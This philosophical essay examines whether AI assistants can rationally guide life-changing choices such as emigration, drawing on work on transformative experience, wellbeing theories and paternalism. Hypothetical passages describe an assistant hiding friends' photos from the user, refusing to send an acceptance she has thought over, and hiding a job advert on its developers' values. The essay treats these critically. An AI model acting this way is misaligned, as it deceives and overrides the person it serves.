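Villiger doubts that a simulation of a person's future self could fill that gap. In principle, developers could train a "digital twin" on someone's data, have it simulate becoming a parent, and let that person talk to the result. But the twin would only be imitating someone who has had a child, and Villiger sees no reason why it should teach the person more than a real parent who used to be like them. How parenthood changes someone also depends on the particular child, whom no system can know in advance. He notes that the developers of Future You, a chatbot that plays a user's older self, stress that it doesn't accurately predict anyone's future. A twin could still help Mara by raising questions she hadn't thought of, but she would have to take those questions to people who have emigrated.

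Villiger's last objection doesn't depend on any limit to the data. Suppose the assistant knows exactly how Mara's values would change, and she has to decide how much her present and future values should count. Pettigrew's formula gives each self a weight and adds up their valuations. Say that life at home is worth 8 to Mara now and will still be worth 8 to her later if she stays. Life abroad is worth 5 by her present values, but 9 by the values she would have after moving. If her present values have weight w and her later values have weight 1 − w, then

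U(stay) = 8

U(go) = 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

Going is better only if w is below 0.25. With equal weights, going scores 7 and she should stay. No one can work out the right weight from a record of her moods, because it depends on how much her future values ought to count.

Pettigrew sees a problem however much weight Mara gives to selves unlike her present one. If she gives them little, she may turn down good lives just because they are unfamiliar. If she gives them a lot, she may have to defer to values she now rejects, as when a left-wing voter considers the views of a possible right-wing future self. And the future self may not be grateful. Chang (2015) opens with a joke in which an angel offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom and, once wise, says she should have taken the money.

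This is Villiger's strongest objection, but it applies only when changing the weights would change the answer. If life abroad were worth 8.5 to Mara by her present values and 9 by her later ones, going would be the better choice whatever weights she used. She could learn from a reliable forecast whether the weights mattered in her case. So his conclusion that AI cannot make transformative choices rational is too broad. However, an assistant that gave Mara a one-word answer would have chosen a weight for her without telling her.

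### Options on a par

Sometimes a person knows the options well and still can't rank them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. Villiger's example is the choice between becoming a doctor, which serves the value of helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which serves the value of understanding. A slightly higher salary for doctors would settle the matter if the two were exactly equal, but it may not if they are on a par.

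In Chang's view, the person can then commit to one option by putting their will behind some feature of it, which gives them a new reason to choose it. A would-be doctor might decide to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's welfare. A person can also drift, picking an option without endorsing anything about it. On this account, no forecast could find the right answer beforehand, because the reason that settles the choice doesn't exist until the person commits.

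Past behaviour can't reveal parity either. If tennis and football are on a par for someone, they may commit to tennis and keep choosing it, like someone who always preferred it, or drift between the two, like someone who is indifferent. A system that learns from behaviour will therefore record parity as a preference or as indifference, and may tell Mara that one option is better when the choice is up to her. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag possible parity when the options serve different kinds of value, neither is clearly ahead, and the data fit several explanations equally well.

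He also thinks a chatbot can help someone commit, for example by mentioning a reason that the person recognises and adopts. It doesn't matter that a machine wrote it. Choosing an option just because the chatbot recommended it wouldn't count as committing, since the person would have no reason of their own.

Parity is controversial. A choice may also feel hard because the person lacks information, because "better" is vague, or because the values can't be compared at all. Levitt's coin-toss study suggests that lack of information explains some hard choices, since undecided people tended to end up happier if the coin told them to make an important change. But people weigh more than happiness, so their options could still have been on a par overall. Mara's assistant would need to know which kind of difficulty she has. More evidence would help if she is missing facts, but would only postpone the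 decision if her options are on a par.

### A right to find out for oneself

If nobody can know what a transformative choice will bring, other people may have less standing to interfere in it. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy* (2023), Akhlaghi asks when it is permissible to try to stop someone from making such a choice. In one of his cases, Jill wins a scholarship to a distant university, and her boyfriend Jack, who hopes to spend his life in their village, considers trying to stop her from going.

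Akhlaghi rejects the view that Jack may interfere when university would be bad for Jill, against her interests or unlikely to maximise her expected utility. Jack can't know any of this beforehand, and it is unclear whether the interests of the present or the future Jill should count. But interference can't always be wrong, because anyone may stop a person who wants to find out what a killing spree is like.

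He proposes that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", which means deciding for themselves whether to discover who they will become by making a transformative choice. This right rests on the value of helping to shape who you are. Others have a matching duty not to interfere, but stronger moral reasons can outweigh it, as they do with the would-be killer. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change a person's core values, so interfering with someone's choice to go to university needs more justification than interfering with their choice to eat a first cheeseburger.

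Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force and manipulation. He accepts that a good argument respects a person's ability to reason, but thinks it can still violate the right if someone offers it too early or too forcefully, or speaks as if they knew what the experience would be like for the other person. A University of Cambridge article on his work gives the examples of telling a friend not to take a job or not to move abroad. Christ's College, Cambridge, adds that he allows some requested advice, such as factual information. By this standard, Mara's assistant may tell her what other emigrants reported. Telling her "Staying will make you happier" is harder to defend, even though she asked, because it implies that the assistant knows what the move would be like for her.

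Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, challenge every part of this account. They say that Akhlaghi offers little argument for the right beyond calling it highly plausible, and that his theory has the same trouble with unknowable outcomes as the ones he rejects. For example, the strength of the right depends on how likely a choice is to change someone's core values, which is one of the things people supposedly can't foresee. They also argue that the right can't hold for many transformative choices and would hold for many that are unlikely to transform anybody.

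They nevertheless agree with Akhlaghi that people are justified in interfering with others' transformative choices, even by argument, much less often than they tend to think, but they don't believe that explaining why requires a new moral right. Their criticism makes it easier to defend persuasion that doesn't claim special insight. If Jack knows that the scholarship runs out after a year, telling Jill makes her better able to decide for herself, even if he hopes she will stay.

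## Whose idea of wellbeing should the system serve?

The developers of Mara's assistant need a view about what makes a life go well, because they have to decide what it should predict about her two options and which prediction should count most when several conflict. Someone can tell Jill that her scholarship runs out after a year without having such a view.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Most philosophical accounts of wellbeing fall into three groups. Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On their view, the assistant should predict how Mara would feel from moment to moment in each place and add up the results to get her total experienced utility. The view is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could be good for Mara if it never affected how she felt.

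Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. People often want things because they are misinformed, so many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if they knew the facts. The assistant would then have to predict what Mara would want if she understood both lives, and which option would give her more of it. Her mood would matter only as far as she cared about it. This approach judges Mara's life by her own desires, but getting what you want doesn't always seem to benefit you. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you meet an ill stranger, hope she recovers, and never hear of her again. If she recovers, you get what you wanted, but your life seems no better for it.

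Objective list theorists think that some things, often including friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The assistant would have to predict whether Mara would have close friends abroad, do work that stretched her and run her own life. It would need to predict her feelings only if pleasure was also on the list. These theories explain why a cheerful life without friends or knowledge seems to lack something. But someone has to write the list, and the list could count an achievement as good for Mara even if she found it pointless.

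*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should design AI to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm. It adds a fourth group, perfectionist theories, on which people flourish by developing virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. It does not favour one theory over the others, because the goods they value often support each other. For example, virtues help people reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but it doesn't help Mara if the option that is better for her work is worse for her mood.

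Life satisfaction, the measure used in most of the survey research, doesn't clearly belong to any one theory. Laukkonen and colleagues group life satisfaction and pleasure together. But people rating their whole lives can take into account anything they care about, so the measure could also fit a desire theory.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection to counting only feelings comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. The machine would stimulate their brains while they floated in a tank, and they would believe they were really making friends or writing novels. If only feelings mattered, anyone whose life would feel better in the machine should plug in for good. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person,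 and the machine would give them only the feeling of both.

One reply is that people refuse to plug into Nozick's machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and whether they would leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay. If people refused to plug in purely because they valued reality, nearly all the students should have chosen to leave. Attachment to the familiar therefore probably explains some of the resistance to the machine, but it doesn't explain why the other half would give up a familiar life for one they knew nothing about.

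A hedonist can also reply that the thought experiment reveals what people want, and that people can want things that do them no good. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade a desire theorist, who thinks that getting what you want is what makes your life go well.

A guidance system could create a small version of the experience machine in ordinary life. Suppose Mara goes abroad and her assistant hides photographs of her old friends meeting without her. She never finds out, and her mood stays higher than it would have been. If only feelings count, the assistant has helped her. But if it also matters that she knows the state of her friendships, she has lost something that a record of her mood would not show.

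### When the measures disagree

Suppose the assistant makes three predictions for each of Mara's options, all on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Abroad | At home | Advantage of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily mood | 6.2 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Life satisfaction | 7.6 | 7.3 | +0.3 |
| Sense of purpose | 8.1 | 6.4 | +1.7 |

A hedonist would advise her to stay, while someone with purpose at the top of their list would advise her to go. Averaging the scores only moves the disagreement to the weights. If mood has weight w, and satisfaction and purpose share the rest equally, the advantage of going is

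−0.7w + (1 − w) × (0.3 + 1.7) / 2 = 1 − 1.7w

Going scores higher unless mood gets more than about 59% of the weight. If the developers leave out purpose and divide the weight between mood and satisfaction, going's advantage is 0.3 − w, so staying scores higher once mood gets more than 30%. Both formulas assume that a point of mood is worth as much as a point of purpose, which nobody has shown.

Hedonists, who judge wellbeing by feelings alone, still face this problem, because people who choose from memory can choose more pain over less. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which still hurt, though clearly less for most students.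 When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the long one.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. Preferring it breaks a rule that Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) compare to a principle of logic, that adding moments of misery to an experience should make it worse overall. Like the colonoscopy patients, the students seem to have judged by the worst moment and the last one. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was worse than the series 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series has more total discomfort (19 compared with 15), but the average of its peak and its end is lower (6 compared with 8).

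Most of the cold-water students could tell which trial had lasted longer, but few seem to have considered duration when they chose. Among the 21 whose discomfort clearly eased at the end, 17 picked the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake, since nobody mentioned a benefit that justified the extra pain, and they think the students would probably have accepted a dry towel after the first minute.

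Calling it a mistake is reasonable for 30 seconds of cold water, but less clearly so for a year abroad, because people think back on important years for the rest of their lives. If Mara often looks back with pleasure on a year that was lonely at the time, those later pleasures are experiences too, and a hedonist has to count them. A system that stopped measuring on the day she came home would leave them out.

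### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

If people always chose the option they expected to make them happiest, a system that predicted happiness would usually serve their desires too, and the disagreement between hedonists and desire theorists would matter less in practice. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this with 2,699 people, including patients in a Denver waiting room, students at Cornell University and a representative sample of US adults. Participants considered pairs of options, such as a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 and left time for about 6. Most said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

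The two answers matched 83% of the time. When they differed, they tended to differ in the same direction. In the example about sleep, 23% of students expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the higher pay, while only 1% did the reverse. Students' answers differed most for a choice rather like Mara's, between a career that followed their interests and a more practical one. In that case, 35% thought following their interests would make them happier but would choose the practical career.

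The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices. It alone explained 38% of the variation, while the other 11 aspects together explained 21% and all 12 explained 41%. When students expected options to make them equally happy, they tended to choose the one that offered more purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. In all seven choices that involved money, people also favored it more when they chose than when they predicted their happiness.

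The choices were imaginary, and the 83% figure is about expected happiness, so it doesn't show how often people end up happier. Asking the same person both questions may also have exaggerated the mismatch. When a separate group answered each question, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

The same team found a similar mismatch in a real decision, US medical students' rankings of hospital training programmes. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014) reports a survey of 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings. The students rated their top programmes on nine features and predicted how happy and how satisfied with life they would be at each programme. The researchers then estimated the weight of each feature in the students'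 choices and in their predictions. The weights are comparable within a column.

| Feature of the programme | Weight in choice | Weight in predicted happiness | Weight in predicted life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Future career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Social life during training | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

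Prestige counted for about one and a half times as much as social life in the students' choices, but for nothing in their predicted happiness. The students might have been accepting a few unhappy years in exchange for a happier career, so the researchers also asked them to predict their happiness later in their careers and in retirement. Even with those predictions included, the weights for happiness differed greatly from the weights in their choices. Predicted life satisfaction matched the students' preferences more closely than predicted happiness did. When two programmes had different predicted scores, students preferred the higher-scoring one 77% of the time for life satisfaction and 71% of the time for happiness.

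A hedonist can treat the mismatches as errors, since people may give too much weight to things they can count or show off, such as pay and prestige. A desire theorist can treat them as evidence that people want more than happiness, and UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists have misinterpreted what people want. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about any mismatches in their own answers, only 7% called them a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret them. This favors the desire theorist, but people don't always spot their own errors.

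A student who gives up a programme they would be happier in for a partner's sake may not be pursuing their own wellbeing on any of the three accounts. If Mara stays at home because her mother needs her, an assistant that considers only what is good for Mara will leave out her main reason for staying.

### What is easy to measure counts for more

A system could neglect purpose and autonomy even if its developers meant to give them full weight, because some parts of wellbeing are harder to predict than others. *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being* covers three studies in which people spoke or wrote about their satisfaction with life and their autonomy, then filled in standard questionnaires on both. GPT-4's predictions from people's words correlated at 0.75 with their life satisfaction scores but only 0.49 with their autonomy scores. When people described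 being satisfied, they tended to use similar words about positive emotions and other people. They described autonomy in more individual ways, which gave the models fewer shared patterns to use.

The difference matters because weaker forecasts bunch more closely around the average, which makes real differences look smaller. If predictions correlate with the truth at r and are as accurate as a straight-line rule can make them, a real difference of one point appears on average as a predicted difference of r² points, which is 0.56 for life satisfaction and 0.24 for autonomy. A system that gave the two predictions equal weight would in effect count autonomy less than half as much as life satisfaction.

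The same thing could happen to Mara's sense of purpose. With equal weights and perfect information, going abroad is better for her by an average of 0.43 points across the three measures. Suppose the assistant can estimate her mood and satisfaction as well as GPT-4 estimated life satisfaction, but her purpose only as well as it estimated autonomy. Her 1.7-point gain in purpose would then appear as 0.41, her 0.7-point loss of mood as 0.39, and her 0.3-point gain in satisfaction as 0.17. The average advantage of going would shrink to 0.06, close enough to zero for a small error in any of the three to reverse the advice. A system with weaker data on life abroad, or with the country biases of current language models, could easily make such an error.

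Developers can reduce the problem by asking people about purpose and autonomy directly, as researchers do with questionnaires. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend following users over long periods and recording changes in their autonomy, skills and resilience as well as their mood. They note that current tests of whether AI supports flourishing mostly score single answers to single questions. Such a test can't detect whether Mara is gradually becoming more dependent on her assistant.

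### Who should set the standard?

Neither philosophy nor data provides an agreed standard of wellbeing, so somebody has to choose one. Laukkonen and colleagues ask who has the standing to define flourishing, and mention individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions. They don't settle the question, but they want many bodies to share the authority. Professional standards, which they discuss elsewhere, are another candidate.

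Mara has the most obvious claim to define her wellbeing, because it is her life. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. But people's preferences can be short-sighted, as when they prefer flattery to the truth. Their values may also come from outside. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana (2025), in *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?*, use the term "value capture" for adopting such values, including those in manipulative marketing, without thinking them over. Mara might care about a 50% raise partly because of years of advertising. Concern about outside influence is a poor reason, though, to let an outsider set the standard for her. A more practical difficulty is that few people will tell an app how much purpose should count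 against mood, so most will get the default.

Companies already set those defaults. Laukkonen and colleagues point to OpenAI's public specification for its models and the constitution that Anthropic issued for Claude in January 2026. Both describe the character a model should have as well as what it must not do. Outsiders can criticise published documents like these, and a company can revise them faster than a legislature can pass a law. The objection is that a handful of people make value judgments for everyone who uses the product. A company may also prefer a measure that suits its business, such as how pleased users are with the conversation. Consultation only partly addresses these problems. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed its specification in places where they disagreed with it, but it still made the final decision and rejected some of their proposals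 as too risky.

Professional standards are an alternative to both. People go to doctors and lawyers for judgment they lack themselves, and normally keep the final decision. An AI tutor would follow the ethics of teaching, and an AI mediator would follow standards of fairness. Professions also have experience of what goes wrong when advisers put their own interests first. However, no profession covers Mara's whole question. A careers adviser, a therapist and a financial planner could each follow their code and still give her different advice. Their training qualifies them to tell her what she is likely to gain and lose, but not how to weigh contented evenings against a meaningful career.

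Communities can draw on local knowledge and shared traditions that a global company lacks. In one experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a demographically representative group of about a thousand people to help draft principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which a parent could buy a set of values for homeschooling from an educational charity and add it to a general model. But communities also put pressure on their members. If Mara's relatives and neighbours think that a good daughter stays close to home, an assistant that follows their standard will repeat what she already hears from them. Moving would also bring her into a different community, so her choice partly determines whose standard would apply.

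A state can make rules that bind every company, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who made them. But a state can also impose one set of values on everybody. Chinese law, for example, requires generative AI to align with the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. Laukkonen and colleagues think any central attempt to define the good life will become paternalistic or authoritarian. That seems right about a full definition, but a government could require companies to disclose which measure of wellbeing they use without telling anyone how to live. States also have their own interests, and a government whose country is losing skilled workers might welcome assistants that give more weight to the comforts of home.

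Developers could try to avoid choosing a standard by building in several. Laukkonen and colleagues describe three ways to do this, drawn from work by Sorensen and colleagues. A model can present the whole range of defensible answers, let the user choose a perspective, or vary its answers to match how common each view is in a population. The third would suit a survey better than a person, since Mara gains nothing from sometimes getting a hedonist's answer because, say, 40% of people are hedonists. The first two would let her see that the advice changes with the standard, and then pick one. Letting her choose still isn't neutral, because some traditions put obedience or social stability above individual choice. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that there is no "view from nowhere" and defend liberty and pluralism as values in their own right.

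The candidates can decide different things. Companies have to choose a default and can say what it is, professionals can set standards for how to advise, and governments can enforce honesty. Mara should set the weights in her table, because she will live with the result and none of the others has better evidence about what those weights should be.

### When a stated aim conflicts with predicted happiness

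Suppose Mara tells the assistant that she wants to do the work she trained for, and it predicts that her mood would be 0.7 points lower if she took the job. The assistant's response should depend on why she wants the job.

If she wants the work because she expects to enjoy her days more, the forecast is directly relevant, because it is evidence that her expectation may be wrong. If she wants to do the work for its own sake, the forecast shows how much enjoyment she might give up, and she may still think the work is worth it. She may also have a conflicting aim, such as spending time with her parents while they are well. The assistant can point out the conflict, but a forecast of her mood doesn't show which aim matters more.

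To find out which it is, the assistant can ask whether she would still want the job if she knew that most days would feel slightly worse. Her answer is more useful if the assistant asks before recommending anything, because the system can change people's standards. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly want systems to prompt reflection and to show uncertainty and trade-offs.

Even a hedonist has some reason to support Mara's aim. John Stuart Mill, who thought happiness was the ultimate goal, wrote that people find it by focusing on something else, such as an art or the good of others. If he was right, an assistant that kept steering her toward whatever would most improve her mood could leave her less happy than one that helped her with her work. The assistant's forecast should in principle include this effect, but a year of mood ratings from a job she merely likes contains little evidence of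 it.

The harder conflict is between what Mara wants now and what she has said she wants in the long run. If she has asked the assistant to hold her to a plan, it can remind her of the plan when she wavers, as an app timer does. Without that request, holding her to the plan has the same weakness as overruling a competent patient because of his old messages. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, but they don't propose a rule.

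## Is it wrong to steer people for their own good?

Governments, doctors and parents had to decide when to overrule people for their own good long before software could. Much of the debate goes back to *On Liberty* (1859), in which John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to act, or stop them from acting, only to prevent harm to other people. He thought that making a person happier was a good reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel them. By that rule, Mara's assistant may tell her that she would be happier at home, and may even press the point when she hasn't asked, but may not stop her from going.

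### Mill's two arguments

One of Mill's arguments is that even the most ordinary people know immeasurably more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders, he wrote, have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong, and even when these are right, outsiders may well misapply them to the individual. He added that nobody else, apart from those closest to a person, has much interest in how that person's life goes.

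An accurate affective forecast would weaken the claim about knowledge, but systems have so far matched people only at predicting moods a few hours ahead. A forecast about emigrating would come from patterns in other people's lives, which are still general presumptions, even when expressed in numbers. But this defence of liberty depends on facts that could change. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that such an argument creates only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. Mill's point about motive holds up better, because a more accurate forecast doesn't make the company that sells it care more about Mara.

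Mill also argued that choosing for oneself has a value of its own. He thought that people exercise their judgment only when they make a choice, and that judgment improves only with use. He accepted that someone could be kept on a good path without using their own judgment, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He compared human nature to a tree, which has to grow from within, rather than a machine built to a model. Akhlaghi has more recently made a related argument for a right to discover who one will become. Followers of Immanuel Kant often go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that overruling competent adults treats them as mere means to their own good.

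Mill accepted that customs are evidence of what other people have learned from experience, but he warned that their experience may be too narrow, or its lesson may not suit a particular person. Even a sound and suitable custom develops none of a person's abilities if they follow it only because it is the custom. The same objections apply to a forecast drawn from thousands of emigrants. More data would broaden the experience behind it, and better matching would make it suit Mara, but neither would give her any practice in choosing.

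Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* applies this argument to AI. It distinguishes tools that extend a person's thinking, such as a map, from a chatbot that replaces it by making the decision. The essay argues that developers can't fix this by adding autonomy to the list of goods the system maximises, because flourishing is an activity that nobody else can do for you. That is convincing about a life run entirely by an assistant, but less so about a single decision. People leave some choices to doctors and accountants and still run their own lives, and Mill's argument doesn't settle how many delegated choices are too many. Experiments can test whether deferring weakens people's judgment.

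The value of choosing can even justify interference. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up all their later choices. Mara would not be giving up hers by taking the new job, so this reason for interfering does not apply to her.

### Impaired choices and mistaken ends

Mill allowed one exception that matters for a guidance system. A passer-by may hold back a man who is about to cross a damaged bridge if there is no way to warn him. Soft paternalists accept interference only in cases like this, where a person may not be acting knowingly and voluntarily. Once they are sure he knows about the damage and still wants to cross, they let him go, whereas hard paternalists would sometimes still stop him.

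Paternalists also differ over whether they may interfere only with a person's means or also with their ends. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't bother with a seat belt, making her wear one serves her own end. But if a motorcyclist truly prefers the wind in his hair to safety, a helmet requirement replaces his end with someone else's.

The table applies both distinctions to five things that Mara's assistant might do.

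| What the assistant does | Is her choice informed? | Whose end does it serve? | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her its forecast when she asks | Yes, and better informed afterwards | Hers | Advice, not paternalism |
| Holds her acceptance overnight because she seems to have misread the salary | Perhaps not | Hers | Soft paternalism |
| Opens a ready-made refusal whenever she replies to the company, because she wants to be happy and it predicts she would be happier at home | Yes | Hers | A nudge about means |
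| Refuses to send an acceptance she has thought over, for the same reason | Yes | Hers | Hard paternalism about means |
| Hides the original job advert, because its developers value a calm life above the ambitious one she wants | She never gets to choose | The developers' | Hard paternalism about ends |

Holding Mara's acceptance overnight is easy to defend, as long as the assistant sends it once she confirms that she has read the salary correctly. But developers may stretch the idea of an impaired choice. Nearly everyone mispredicts their feelings, so if ordinary forecasting errors counted as impairments, soft paternalism would permit interference with almost any decision. The man on the bridge is a special case because nobody can warn him. Mara can read a warning, and if she still wants to go, her disagreement with the forecast is not evidence that her judgment is impaired.

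The distinction between means and ends can also be unclear. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes correcting people by a standard within their own outlook from correcting them by one wholly outside it, and counts a person's "true" or "ideal" self as part of their own outlook. Someone could therefore argue that Mara's ideal self would want the job less, but anyone who dislikes her ambition could make the same argument.

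### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because people keep all their options, and paternalistic because it steers them towards the options that would improve their lives. In *Nudge* (2008), they say they aim to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, explains that this test limits what a paternalist may do and was never meant to show that nudging isn't paternalistic. His example is a satnav, which finds the best route to a destination the driver has picked.

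Sugden (2017) replies that if a satnav is paternalistic, so is a hired mechanic or gardener, and the word loses its meaning. He is right if paternalism requires a lack of consent, since drivers ask for directions. But the satnav comparison fits Mara's case badly, because she hasn't settled on a destination.

The test works well when people already know what they want. Sunstein imagines Edna, a professor who means to join her university's pension scheme but never gets round to it until the university enrols her automatically, and Ted, who wants to stop smoking and quits after seeing gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. Both are glad of the result. The difficult case is Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor recommends it and emphasises what he could lose without it, but refuses if the doctor advises against it and emphasises what he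 could lose by having it. Either way, he thinks he has done the right thing.

Mara may be in Thomas's position. Let S(x) be how good she would judge option x to be if the assistant had steered her towards staying, and G(x) how good she would judge it if the assistant had steered her towards going. Steering her towards staying passes the test if

S(stay) > S(go)

and steering her towards going passes if

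G(go) > G(stay)

Both can be true at once. The study in which students came to like a print more when they couldn't exchange it suggests that this happens often, since people look for the good side of whatever they are stuck with. So even if a company found that nearly all its users were pleased with where its assistant had steered them, it could still know very little about whether the assistant had steered them well.

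Sunstein accepts that the test gives no single answer in such cases, though it still rules out any steering that people would later regret. He suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people choose when they have to decide actively. For Mara, investigating welfare directly would mean forecasting her feelings and deciding which of them matter most, a judgment that the test was supposed to leave to her. Sunstein also acknowledges that people could be made to approve of how they were steered, and quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero has come to love Big Brother.

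Sugden doubts that Thomas's approval would last even until the operation. On the way there, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgment depends on how someone presents the options, we can't use it to decide how to present them.

### Is there a true preference to serve?

To get around this, a planner could try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. *Nudge* describes bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach treats each person as a rational agent with fixed preferences, trapped inside a shell of psychological errors. They see no psychological basis for that picture.

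Removing the errors may not reveal a fixed preference. Sunstein himself describes a cafeteria customer who, without making a mistake, takes the first dish she sees because she is busy and the choice isn't worth her time. Her choice depends on the display, so it can't show which display would be best. Mara might likewise correct every exaggerated fear about loneliness and still, without making a mistake, lean towards going when she thinks about her work and towards staying when she thinks about her parents.

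Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, adds that people seldom see their own choices as errors. He imagines Jane, an overweight woman who knows what dieticians advise but usually picks cake over fruit. She might say that she can't resist the cake, but she might also say that she would rather enjoy her food than live to a great age, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that the experts will soon change their minds. If she stands by those reasons, nobody can claim that, by her own judgement, she wants to be nudged towards the fruit, even if an observer thinks she is fooling herself.

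The two men also disagree about how common Ted's situation is. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden replied that the question was very easy to say yes to, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He preferred to count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. That is a small share, although it could reach nearly 6% over a year if no account was locked twice.

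*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea of a corrected preference by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to an inner rational agent. Suppose Mara says that family matters far more to her than money, and then takes a job purely for the money. Her attitudes clash, and a friend could point this out without imagining a wiser Mara inside her. This defence is plausible when one of the attitudes is clearly more important to the person. If Mara cares equally about her work and her parents, she could make her attitudes consistent by compromising on either, so an assistant couldn't use consistency to decide which option to favour.

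### Can the planner know enough?

Even if people do have true preferences, a planner might not be able to find them. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) developed this objection from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't gather knowledge scattered among millions of people. In *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking* (2019), they list what a paternalist would have to know, including people's true preferences, the size of their biases, how those biases interact, what people already do to correct them, and how much all this varies from person to person.

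Biases can interact, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to correct affective forecasts. Suppose Mara exaggerates how lonely she would be if she moved, which makes moving look 1 point worse than it would be. She also exaggerates how much she would enjoy the pay rise, which makes moving look 0.8 points better. Together, these errors make her underrate moving by only 0.2 points. An assistant that corrected only her fear of loneliness would leave her overrating it by 0.8. Or she may know that she always dreads change and have already allowed for it, in which case a second correction would make her overrate moving.

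A personal assistant could learn Mara's habitual errors more easily than a government could, by asking her to forecast her feelings and comparing the forecasts with how she later felt. This would work for frequent choices, such as dinners and weekends, but less well for emigrating, which she may do only once. *Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2010), a blog post summarising the objection, grants that policymakers with all the relevant information could improve people's lives by their own standards. The objection would therefore weaken if systems learned enough, but Sugden's would remain, because more data can't reveal a preference that doesn't exist.

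Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, quote Sunstein as saying that planners might see a bias where there is none, have bad incentives, give in to well-organised private groups or be biased themselves. He still thinks a corrective response is "on the table". Leaving people free to ignore a nudge limits the damage when the planner is wrong.

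### Coercion and unavoidable influence

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks that this freedom is often a weakness. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues that it can be right to coerce people who regularly choose badly by the standard of their own goals, if a nudge would leave many of them doing so. She would ban cigarettes, for example. She supports a ban only if the activity conflicts with people's long-term goals, the ban works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no other measure would be more efficient. She also denies that nudges are more respectful than bans, since nudges too assume that people can't be trusted to reason well, and work by exploiting their poor reasoning.

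Her argument seriously challenges anyone who defends nudges purely by their results, but it doesn't support letting an assistant block Mara's move. Smoking harms most smokers in much the same way, and many of them want to stop, whereas Mara's goals conflict with each other. If a system that picked the better option 58% of the time could enforce its choices, it would trap 42% of people in the worse one.

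Sunstein's best-known reply to critics is that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and an employer has to either enrol new staff in the pension scheme, leave them out or make them decide. Mara's assistant also has to put one of her options first.

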